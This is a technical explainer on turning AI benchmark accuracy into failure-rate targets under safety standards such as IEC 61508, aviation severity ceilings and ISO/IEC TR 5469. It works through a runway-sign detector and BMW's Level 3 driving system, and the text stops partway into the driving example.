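# Converting Benchmark Accuracy into Failure-Rate Targets for High-Stakes AI

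## What a benchmark score reports and what a safety standard requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and benchmark accuracy is the share of those items that an AI system answers correctly. Engineers who build equipment that can injure people instead use a failure-rate target, which is the highest rate of failure, per use or per hour of operation, that a given function may have. They first decide how often they can accept a given harm, then derive the target from that. People may want to convert between the two, either to estimate how much harm to expect from a system with a known score or to find what score would keep harm to an acceptable level.

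Converting benchmark accuracy into a failure-rate target takes little arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in the other numbers the conversion needs, because a system that scores 95% may be harmless in one job and intolerable in another, and you can't tell which from the test set.

### What the score counts

Suppose a tumour detector is tested on 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. It flags 270 scans, of which 90 show a tumour and 180 do not. It therefore judges 9,810 scans correctly, an accuracy of 98.1%. Its recall (which doctors call sensitivity), the share of tumours it found, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged scans that show a tumour, is one third. A detector that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%, but a recall of zero.

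Assessing the risk of missed tumours therefore requires recall, while assessing the risk of needless biopsies requires the count of false alarms. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) make the general point in a technical report on AI in safety functions that a single metric discards information, which can include evidence of a safety problem. They suggest examining safety-related misclassifications separately.

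A score also depends on the mix of test items. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) distinguish accuracy on a test set from what they call true accuracy, the average over every image a model could be given in use. The usual margins of error hold only if the test set is a random sample of those images, which it seldom is. Dataset builders tend to choose a list of classes and collect images for each from search engines or their own cameras. Survey statisticians call this method quota sampling and consider it unreliable. Goldman and Tsotsos cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these by the same procedure as the originals.

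They conclude that evaluation on withheld test sets has little statistical foundation, a stronger claim than their own examples support. They allow that all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided its X-rays change little from year to year. Their argument therefore applies to convenience collections, which include many public image benchmarks, but not necessarily to test sets collected where the system will be used.

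The missing information is what safety engineers call the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in real use. For example, a hypothetical system might err on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. On a test set where 10% of cases are rare, it errs 2.9% of the time and scores 97.1%. In a hospital where 30% of cases are of the rare type, it errs 6.7% of the time.

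### From errors to harm

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, supplies the vocabulary that ISO/IEC use for AI. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in practice some state or behaviour of the whole system, such as a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Two further terms describe the circumstances. Exposure is how often, or for what share of the time, people are in the situation where the hazard matters. Controllability is the chance that someone or something averts the harm after the system has erred. (Carmakers grade each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, in classes that their own standard lays down.)

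With a demand defined as one occasion on which the system has to act, these ideas fit into one line:

> harms per year = demands per year × error rate in real use × share of errors that are dangerous × share of dangerous errors that nobody catches

A hypothetical advisory system that is used a million times a year and errs in 5% of those uses makes 50,000 errors a year. If 2% of the errors are dangerous, there are 1,000 dangerous errors, and if users fail to catch 20% of those, 200 people a year come to harm.

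The same calculation can also convert a limit on harm into a maximum error rate. If the operator of this system accepts one harm a year and nothing else changes, the error rate can be at most 1/(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.20) = 1/4,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The system would need to be right 99.975% of the time. It is now right 95% of the time, so its error rate is 200 times the limit.

A benchmark measures only one of the four factors, the error rate, and only for its own mix of items. The number of demands depends on the market or the clinic. The dangerous share depends on what people do with the answers, and a benchmark helps estimate it only if someone grades each wrong answer by the harm that would follow. Whether a user catches an error depends on the user, the time available and how plausible the error looks. "Dangerous" also needs a severity threshold, so an analyst who cares about both bruises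 and deaths has to run the calculation once for each, with a different dangerous share and a different acceptable number.

These other factors can outweigh the score. If a rival system errs in only 3% of uses, but one in ten of its errors is dangerous, then with the same users it causes 600 harms a year, three times as many as the less accurate system.

The last factor has an equally large effect. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it accepts a rate as low as one in a hundred, but no lower. Replacing the 20% in the example with one in ten lowers the required accuracy to 99.95%, and replacing it with one in a hundred lowers it to 99.5%. But HSE's figures are for a trained operator responding to an alarm. A wrong answer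 from an AI system usually comes without an alarm and looks much like a right one, so there is no particular reason to expect users to do as well.

The multiplication is exact only if each share is measured among the cases left over from the previous step, so the dangerous share must be a share of real errors, and the uncaught share a share of dangerous errors. An analyst who measures how well users catch errors in general, and applies that to the dangerous ones, assumes that both kinds are equally easy to spot, which may not be true. For example, a blurred scan can lead both the model and the doctor to the wrong answer. Safety engineers treat such common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several checks fail at once, as a separate item in their analysis.

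### The bands of IEC 61508 and the aviation scale

Convention partly determines how low a failure rate has to be, and two conventions dominate. IEC 61508 sets failure-rate targets for safety functions, which are actions a system must perform to bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there. IEC's overview of the standard (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The engineer estimates how often harm would occur without the function, then requires the function to reduce that to a tolerable frequency. In IEC's worked case, an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years. To reduce the risk by a factor of 80, to one death in 800 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 80.

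The standard defines four levels of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The low-demand column below applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the other column applies to functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | Corresponding risk reduction | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
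|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | > 10,000 to ≤ 100,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | > 1,000 to ≤ 10,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | > 100 to ≤ 1,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | > 10 to ≤ 100 | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

The once-a-year boundary matters for AI because it can change which SIL a system's error rate falls in. The advisory system above makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a million uses, or 10⁻³ per use, which is SIL 2 in the per-demand column. But suppose the million uses come from 10,000 devices, each available around the clock and answering a hundred questions a year. Each device is then used more than once a year, so the hourly column applies. Together the devices run for 87.6 million hours a year, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour, just too high even for SIL 1. If the users' checks count as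 part of the function, as HSE counts an operator whose action the function depends on, the rate falls to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within SIL 1. The results differ for the same model because a SIL applies to a function in its setting, not to a model alone.

Papers on AI sometimes quote the bands loosely. Goldman and Tsotsos, for instance, print only the upper end of each, so that 10⁻⁴ per use stands as the acceptable rate for SIL 4, although a function that fails at exactly that rate belongs in SIL 3. They also move from limits per driving hour to limits per image without a conversion. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would come to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per image if a single misread image were enough to cause one. (It seldom is, since a car can draw on many successive images.)

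Official pages can also be wrong. HSE's guidance, written when parts of the standard were still in draft, gives the limit for SIL 4 in low-demand use as 10⁻⁶ per demand. That is ten times stricter than the standard's lower limit of 10⁻⁵, as reproduced by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. IEC's own overview also implies a limit of 10⁻⁵, since it gives a maximum risk reduction of 100,000.

Civil aviation regulators grade failure conditions by severity and set a ceiling on the average probability of each grade. A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft that affects it or its occupants. The ceiling for a minor condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) cites the official description of a minor condition: a slight loss of capability or safety margin, some discomfort for passengers, or a little more work for the crew.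 For large transport aeroplanes, the ceilings for more severe conditions are 10⁻⁵ for major, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic. One event in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flight.

These ceilings apply to the whole aircraft. Engineers derive limits for individual parts using a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the probability of an aircraft-level failure from the failure probabilities of the parts. They adjust the parts' limits until the calculated probability is within the ceiling.

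### Failure probability or rigorous development

In that division, aviation engineers allocate failure probabilities to hardware items but not to software. As Pai explains, the prevailing software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and set development assurance levels instead. The worse the effect of a failure, the more rigorous the process developers must follow to look for and correct errors. A function whose failure would be catastrophic therefore gets the lowest permitted failure probability for its hardware and the most demanding development process for its software.

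The reason is that hardware and software fail differently. A relay wears out at an unpredictable time, while a mistake in a program is there from the start and the same input triggers it every time. Standards call software failures like this systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, procedures or documents. The IEC presents systematic failures as the main reason for having SILs, so IEC 61508 ties each level to prescribed development methods as well as a failure rate. The IEC's overview cites a study by the British regulator of 34 incidents involving control systems. The specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and in more than 60% the fault was in the system before it entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but the findings explain why engineers trust a careful process over a reliability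 estimate for code.

A learned model is software, and once its training is over it is usually just as deterministic. Pai treats it as a function *f* that returns the same answer to the same input every time, right or wrong. What varies is the input. He therefore defines the model's probability of failure as

> Pr(failure) = Σ 1(*f* is wrong on *x*) × Pr(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs *x*, the first term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Pr(*x*) is the probability that *x* turns up in use. This is the error rate in real use from the basic conversion. Benchmark accuracy comes from a similar sum with two changes: it runs over the test items only, and it gives each of them equal weight.

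One could write the same sum for any program, but it is hard to avoid with learned models, for two reasons. Developers of ordinary software check the code against a specification and expect to remove the errors they find. In machine learning, as ISO/IEC point out, the training data replace the specification, so there are no individual statements to check against. Learned models also generalise imperfectly, which leaves errors that nobody expects to remove entirely. If a developer knows that a model misses some share of the objects it should detect, but claims only that the development process was rigorous, the safety assessment omits the most relevant fact.

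Pai expects aviation to require both an assurance level and a numerical objective for components with learned models. He notes that some regulatory publications already propose this link, but the guidance so far does not explain how to derive a model's requirements from a safety objective or which metrics to include in them.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software could work in theory but remains controversial. The controversy is understandable, because the probability in the formula depends on both the model and the operational profile. A change of hospital or season therefore changes it even when the model stays the same, and very low values take enormous amounts of testing to establish. These are good reasons to distrust a failure probability presented without other evidence, but weaker reasons to do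 without one, since a rigorous process gives no estimate of how often the model will be wrong.

The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods used to produce AI algorithms and those that conventional safety standards recommend. The methods differ so much that developers cannot show compliance in the usual way and have to offer an alternative safety argument.

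### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

The most direct international attempt to fill that gap is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It contains guidance and no binding requirements, but Ladkin says that courts and other outsiders still treat such documents as evidence of good practice.

It sorts each use of AI in two ways. The usage level records how close the AI is to the safety function:

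- A1 and A2: the AI works inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible (A1) or not possible (A2), as when it only runs diagnostics.
- B1 and B2: developers use the AI only while they build the system, with the same distinction.
- C: the AI lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act.
- D: the AI has no influence on the safety function, because the designers have isolated it.

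The technology class indicates how far existing standards apply. They cover Class I technology, such as a simple linear model whose parameters an engineer set by hand. Class II technology needs additional methods that developers can identify. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of properties and methods when they wrote the classification. The software libraries a neural network runs on may belong to Class I, while the network itself more likely belongs to Class II or III.

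Higher accuracy suggests better quality but is generally not enough to ensure the required safety properties. The approach ISO/IEC describe starts from the hazard analysis. Developers check that the test data include every safety-relevant scenario in that analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and are sufficiently numerous and diverse. They also check that the model's results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. The intended probability of risk reduction helps determine how much test data each risk needs. Thresholds on metrics can form part of the final safety argument, which must also be consistent with an accepted criterion for tolerable risk, such as positive risk balance, meaning less harm on average with the system than without it.

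The document does allow for statistics. For a given distribution of inputs, testers can put a confidence interval on the maximum error rate, though not a hard upper bound, and only if they assume that the test data resemble the data in operation. ISO/IEC also consider it appropriate to test more of the rare events that have grave effects, in proportion to risk instead of frequency. This is sensible for finding faults, but the resulting score no longer estimates the failure rate in use unless the testers weight the items back to their real frequencies. The statistics are meant to help justify Class III technology as well as Class II, which is in tension with the statement that no adequate methods for Class III exist.

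Much of the remaining advice concerns the system around the model: a monitor that detects unsafe outputs and switches to a safe state, a conventional controller that confines the AI to a safe range, or several models that differ in training data and design. In the basic conversion, these measures mostly reduce the share of dangerous errors that get through, without changing the model's accuracy.

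Ladkin objects to the way TR 5469 describes an AI system. As he reads it, the model is a store of knowledge, and the algorithm is a conventional program that queries the model and returns something like a prediction. In an adaptive flight controller, by contrast, the learned part issues the commands itself, and a wrong command can lead directly to harm. In NASA trials that began in the 1990s, for example, a neural network turned the pilot's ordinary commands into differences in engine thrust, so that an MD-11 airliner could fly and land on thrust alone, and the network kept adapting during the flight. Ladkin concludes that the guidance does not apply to adaptive control.

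Some of this depends on wording that is not in the published text. The passages Ladkin quotes contrast a model with an algorithm, whereas the published version contrasts a model with its parameters. A network whose weights hold the knowledge fits that description well enough, whether it predicts or steers. But his conclusion still holds, because the notes to the classification table restrict usage levels A1 to C to models that learn only during development, and permit learning in operation only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The table therefore does not cover a controller that adapts in flight. Ladkin's own proposal is modest. He would find out which queries the rest of the system will put to the model and argue that the model is accurate on those, which is close to the idea of an operational profile.

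ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469 called ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts. Its first part sets requirements, whereas TR 5469 described options. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, developers will use it alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, reports no change of scope from TR 5469. The third part gives examples of application, and voting on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

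### Where machine learning departs from safety engineering

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains in more detail why the two disciplines fit together badly. In a conventional safety assessment, engineers identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, develop safeguards, write safety requirements, design to those requirements, verify and validate the result, and then monitor it in service. This process relies on complete and correct knowledge of the system and its constraints, and learned components undermine that reliance at several points.

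Computer vision has high error rates by the standards of safety engineering, partly because distant objects and bad weather make images ambiguous and training data have gaps and wrong labels. A model may also rely on a spurious cue. One classifier the committee mentions distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. The committee expects that learned perception will never be perfect and wants designers to plan for its errors.

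Developers usually protect a system against unfamiliar conditions by confining it to its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. But a car allowed to drive itself only in daylight and clear weather has to recognise fog, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component makes the same kind of errors as the system it protects. Even inside the domain, a system on public roads will meet objects that did not exist when its developers collected the data. Detecting these new objects is also unreliable, because a network represents only the features its training task required.

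Statistical learning achieves a low average error by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Benchmarks usually report that average, while safety engineers worry most about the rare cases. When the mix of cases (the operational profile) changes, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts a model from a university hospital, the same model's error rate rises. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem in medical imaging.

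Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but a system with imperfect sensors can instead act cautiously when it is uncertain. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer up. This makes fewer of its classifier's errors dangerous, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

The National Academies committee finds that existing guidance cannot meet the stringent needs of safety-critical systems and that new standards and test methods are necessary. It also wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. The committee is stricter about human checks than much current AI practice. Medical imaging tools commonly advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. The committee calls this generally inconsistent with many safety-critical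 approaches, which require a system to be shown to comply without human intervention. Under that rule, the calculation for the advisory system with a million uses a year can no longer count on users to catch mistakes. The share of mistakes assumed to go uncaught rises from 20% to 100%, and the accuracy required to limit harm to one case a year rises from 99.975% to 99.995%.

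## A runway-sign detector: from an aviation safety target to a recall requirement

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, converts an aviation safety target into a benchmark requirement for an aircraft neural network that detects No Entry signs at airports. He starts from aviation's accepted failure rate for a cockpit alert and calculates the recall the network must reach and the number of images needed to test it. The arithmetic is short enough to check by hand, but it depends on an assumption about successive camera images. Dropping that assumption cuts the permitted miss rate by a factor of about a thousand.

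### The alert and its target

The network is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the view ahead, and the network classifies each image as showing a No Entry sign or not. These signs mark areas the aircraft must not enter, such as a taxiway that is one-way in the opposite direction or a road that crosses its path. Other software uses several images to decide whether a sign is there, and if so, a controller alerts the crew.

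Pai leaves aside the system's ability to apply the brakes and assesses the alert as an extra layer of protection for a pilot who should see the sign and slow down anyway. A missing alert therefore counts only as a minor failure condition, with a ceiling of 10⁻³ per flight hour. This target already includes the pilot's check, which the basic conversion treats as a separate factor. If the crew relied on the system to stop the aircraft, a miss would presumably be graded as more severe, and the ceiling for the next grade up is a hundred times lower.

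A missed sign, a hardware fault or a malfunction of the flight warning system can each prevent an alert, so engineers use a fault tree to divide the ceiling among the causes. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, allotted missed signs 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They assumed a four-hour flight, so this comes to 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the ceiling. They also assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so they halved the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai keeps this number but labels it a limit per flight or per taxi operation. Because of the halving, it only makes sense as a limit per encounter with a sign, which allows one miss in 5,000 encounters.

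Pai corrects the tree in one place. If an alert fails to appear while all the equipment is working, he classes that as a malfunction, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues had treated it as a loss of the alert function.

Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, so both studies depart from convention by including the network's imperfect performance in the fault tree. Pai justifies the exception with his definition of a learned model's failure probability. Without an entry for the network's performance, the fault tree would not provide a numerical target for the network.

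### Six detections in twelve images

The system checks twelve images in a row and confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them, whether or not those six are consecutive. An encounter fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve.

The number twelve follows from how fast the aircraft moves and how soon it has to stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes three seconds to react, the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, and the network has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to take all twelve images.

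Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and suppose the misses are independent, so that a miss on one image makes a miss on the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses in twelve images then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability that the system fails to confirm the sign is

> Pr(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

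where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. Take *p* = 0.1. The probability of missing seven particular images and detecting the other five is 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. There are 792 ways to choose the seven, which brings the probability of exactly seven misses to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add a little, for a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

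Setting the formula equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and solving for *p* gives a maximum tolerable miss probability of 0.124 per image. Pai leaves a margin and requires at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can be good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000, because the system misses a sign only if the network misses it seven times in a little over a second.

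The result depends on the voting rule as well as the network. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the limit on *p* would rise to about 0.17, and if seven were required, it would fall to about 0.083. A lower threshold tolerates more misses but also lets more false detections through, and a crew that hears too many false alerts may stop responding to alerts. Pai derives no limit for false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. He also assumes that the camera works, no data are lost on the way to the controller, and nothing in view looks like a No Entry sign.

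Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss probability of 0.19, which corresponds to a recall of 81%. They required five detections and used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when each event is unlikely. According to Pai, they acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise and gave only a weak justification for their choices. Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the voting rule, since the binomial formula gives a limit of 0.17 with a threshold of five. The rest comes from the Poisson approximation, which makes the requirement too loose. At a miss probability of 0.19, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter, twice the target.

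Pai also limits the share of images missed within one encounter, which he calls the tolerable miss ratio. He sets it one standard deviation above the average share expected at *p* = 0.1, which gives 0.187, or at most two misses in twelve images. If misses are independent, a network that exactly met the recall requirement would still miss three or more images in 11% of encounters. The ratio may therefore be useful as a warning sign, but it is too strict as a limit for every encounter.

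### How large the test set must be

The limit of 0.124 applies to the true miss probability, the average over all the images with a sign that the network will meet in operation. Nobody can observe that directly. A test set only gives an estimate, so the developer needs to know how far the estimate may be off. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance of a misleading test:

> Pr(measured and true miss rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

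Here *n* is the number of independent test images and ε is the tolerance. To keep the chance of a misleading test below some value δ, the developer needs

> *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

He sets the tolerance to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to 10⁻³. The logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,393 images after rounding up. If the network misses 10% of a test set this size, its true miss probability is at most 11.2%, with 99.9% confidence.

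Hoeffding's inequality requires a large sample because it holds for any distribution of errors. Pai notes that other methods need fewer images if their assumptions hold. The usual normal approximation gives about 7,000 for the same tolerance and confidence. Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample, so any method needs many images when the margin is thin.

He chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, but the target limits how often the system misses signs, while δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes a poor network look acceptable. A regulator could reasonably want δ to be lower or higher than 10⁻³ without changing the target.

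The images also have to represent real operation, and the miss probability stays constant only while the mix of images stays the same. New sign designs or a move to snowier airports could change the miss probability, so Pai wants developers to define the operational design domain carefully and consider how long conditions should stay stable.

Independence matters as much here as in the voting formula. If a developer collects the 26,393 images in runs of twelve consecutive frames, the images come from only about 2,200 approaches to a sign. Images from one approach show the same sign in the same weather and light, so the test set contains much less information than its size suggests.

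### When the misses come together

Problems such as low sun, a dirty lens or a half-hidden sign will usually last longer than 1.2 seconds and affect all twelve images. The network is also deterministic and has no memory, so it will often give the same answer to two nearly identical images. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and that the independence condition does not hold, but he does not estimate how strongly the misses cluster.

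For example, suppose the network's overall recall is 90%, but in 1% of encounters it misses the sign in every image. In the other 99% of encounters, it misses the sign in about 9.1% of images, and if those misses are independent, they hardly ever add up to seven. But the system always fails when the network misses the sign in every image, so it misses about 10⁻² of all signs, fifty times the target.

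Milder clustering of misses also raises the failure rate. Some encounters may be harder than others, so the miss probability varies between them. A common model draws each encounter's miss probability from a beta distribution, which gives any two images in the same encounter a fixed correlation. The table compares several patterns, all with a recall of exactly 90%.

| Pattern of misses | Missed signs per encounter | Relative to the target |
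|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | one quarter |
| Correlation of 0.01 between images | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | just within it |
| Correlation of 0.1 between images | 8 × 10⁻³ | 40 times |
| 1% of encounters missed in every image, other misses independent | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| Every encounter either detected in all images or missed in all | 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

The margin between 0.124 and 0.1 therefore allows for a correlation of only about 0.01. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are probably more correlated than that, although only measurements on real approaches could confirm it.

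If nothing is assumed about how misses are correlated, 90% recall guarantees only that at most 17% of encounters fail, because an average encounter has 1.2 misses and a failure needs at least seven (1.2/7 ≈ 17%). The failure rate reaches this limit if misses always come in groups of exactly seven, is zero if they are spread evenly over the encounters, and can be anywhere in between. To guarantee the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for any pattern of misses, the miss probability per image would have to be at most 7/12 of the target, or about 0.012%. This requires a recall of 99.988%, compared with 87.6% if misses are independent.

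The independence assumption matters even more when the target is strict. With independent misses and the same voting rule, a recall of about 96% would meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per encounter, and 98% would meet 10⁻⁹. By this calculation, raising recall from 90% to 98% cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 50,000. But if the network always misses even one sign in 10,000, the failure rate can't fall below 10⁻⁴, however well it detects the others.

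A recall test can't rule out such blind spots. If the detector completely misses one encounter in 5,000, it reaches the maximum failure rate the target allows, yet its recall drops by only 0.02 percentage points. The test with 26,393 images has a tolerance of 1.2 points, sixty times that drop.

### Whether the defence holds

Pai anticipates this objection and replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, never to verify that a system meets them. Whoever verifies the system must use realistic sequences of images, with their correlations, and must check every requirement, including the original target of fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs. A network that never detects 1% of signs would fail that check, whatever its recall.

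This is a good answer for the safety of the aircraft, but it changes what the recall figure is for. The derivation was meant to translate the target into something a developer can measure on single images. If the developer still has to test whole encounters against the target, a recall of 90% shows only that the network is worth testing further. That figure isn't strictly a minimum either, since a network with lower recall could meet the target if its misses were spread evenly across encounters.

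He also makes the stronger claim that the derived requirements describe the tolerable worst case, and that any system verified to meet them will also meet the target. He reasons that the network's behaviour could in principle range from always right to always wrong, with random misses somewhere in between. If "the requirements" means the recall of 90%, the example above refutes the claim, because that network has the required recall and misses fifty times too many signs. If it includes the target itself, the claim is true but doesn't show that 90% recall is enough. The argument fails because clustered misses are worse than random ones at the same recall.

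The full test looks feasible for this alert. To show at 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, a tester needs about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. Even a smaller collection would reveal a serious problem if the tester grouped the images by approach. In 2,200 approaches, a network that could not detect 1% of signs would miss the sign completely in about 22, while one that just met the target would be expected to do so in fewer than one.

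For a target of 10⁻⁷, the same calculation requires 30 million encounters. A developer would then be tempted to argue from recall on single images, but that argument would depend mostly on the independence assumption. More frames from the same camera would help little. A second sensor that fails for different reasons could help more, though its designers would have to show that its failures are independent of the camera's.

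### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

European regulators want model performance linked to safety targets but have not prescribed how to calculate that link. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), lists "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" as part of AI assurance and suggests that authorities ask applicants how their evidence connects to that assessment. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. This matters for the sign detector because its mild target depends on an attentive pilot. EASA does not specify in the paper which metric to use or how to derive its value.

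EASA classifies AI systems by the role people play. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. An alert about a No Entry sign would belong to Level 1, and automatic braking that the crew can override would probably belong to Level 2. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, the agency released a proposed third issue that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). EASA (2026) described it as the last concept paper under its current roadmap.

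The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the agency proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public could comment until March 2026 and that the agency had not published its replies by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned to issue it in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

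Industry is writing a more detailed standard. SAE International, a US engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE's half is called G-34 and EUROCAE's is called WG-114. So far the committee has published a taxonomy and a statement of concerns about existing standards. Its main document, on developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning, will appear as ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

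The committee has postponed that document. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) still aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to their slides from that August, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

A companion document with worked use cases has also been delayed, from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027. Pai says that parts of his work have informed the committee, so the use cases may well include a conversion like his. If they do, developers will need to know whether the recall figure counts as evidence of safety or only as a design goal, and how many complete encounters they have to test.

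## A traffic-jam driving system: from accident statistics to component limits

Pai could start from a limit that aviation regulators had already set, but developers of self-driving cars often start from the accident record of human drivers. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used that record for its first Level 3 system, working down from injuries per hour to the performance of individual sensors. They warn that they chose their examples for clarity at the expense of realism, so the figures below illustrate the method and don't measure the safety of BMW's cars.

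At Level 3 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, the car does all the driving under stated conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time. The system, Personal Pilot L3, drove at up to 60 km/h on German motorways with separated carriageways, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. It used cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the car braked to a controlled stop.

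BMW introduced the option in March 2024 for 6,000 euros. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February 2026 that the company had left it out of the facelifted 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that development continues.

### Positive risk balance as a number

Positive risk balance requires less harm with the system than without it. Werling and colleagues turn this into a comparison with human drivers on three rates, which are injuries that are light or worse, injuries that are severe or worse, and deaths. The system's rate must be lower on all three, by a safety factor greater than one.

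In their example, people drive for 10⁹ hours in the kind of traffic the system is meant for, and the accident statistics show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The human rate of severe or fatal injuries is 150/10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one every 6.7 million hours. The rate of deaths alone is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The result depends on which human driving the analyst counts. If BMW removes a difficult situation from the operational design domain, the system has fewer chances to fail, but the target may become stricter because human drivers crash less in the remaining situations. The system's tally excludes collisions that other road users cause and that the system could not have prevented. The human statistics should exclude the same kind of collision, or the comparison will favour the system.

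A large fleet would need many years to demonstrate such a low rate through test driving alone, so the paper divides the permitted risk among hazard scenarios and derives a limit for each.

### Solving for the permitted failure probability

For a scenario that occurs as a brief event, the calculation is

> injury rate = scenario rate × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

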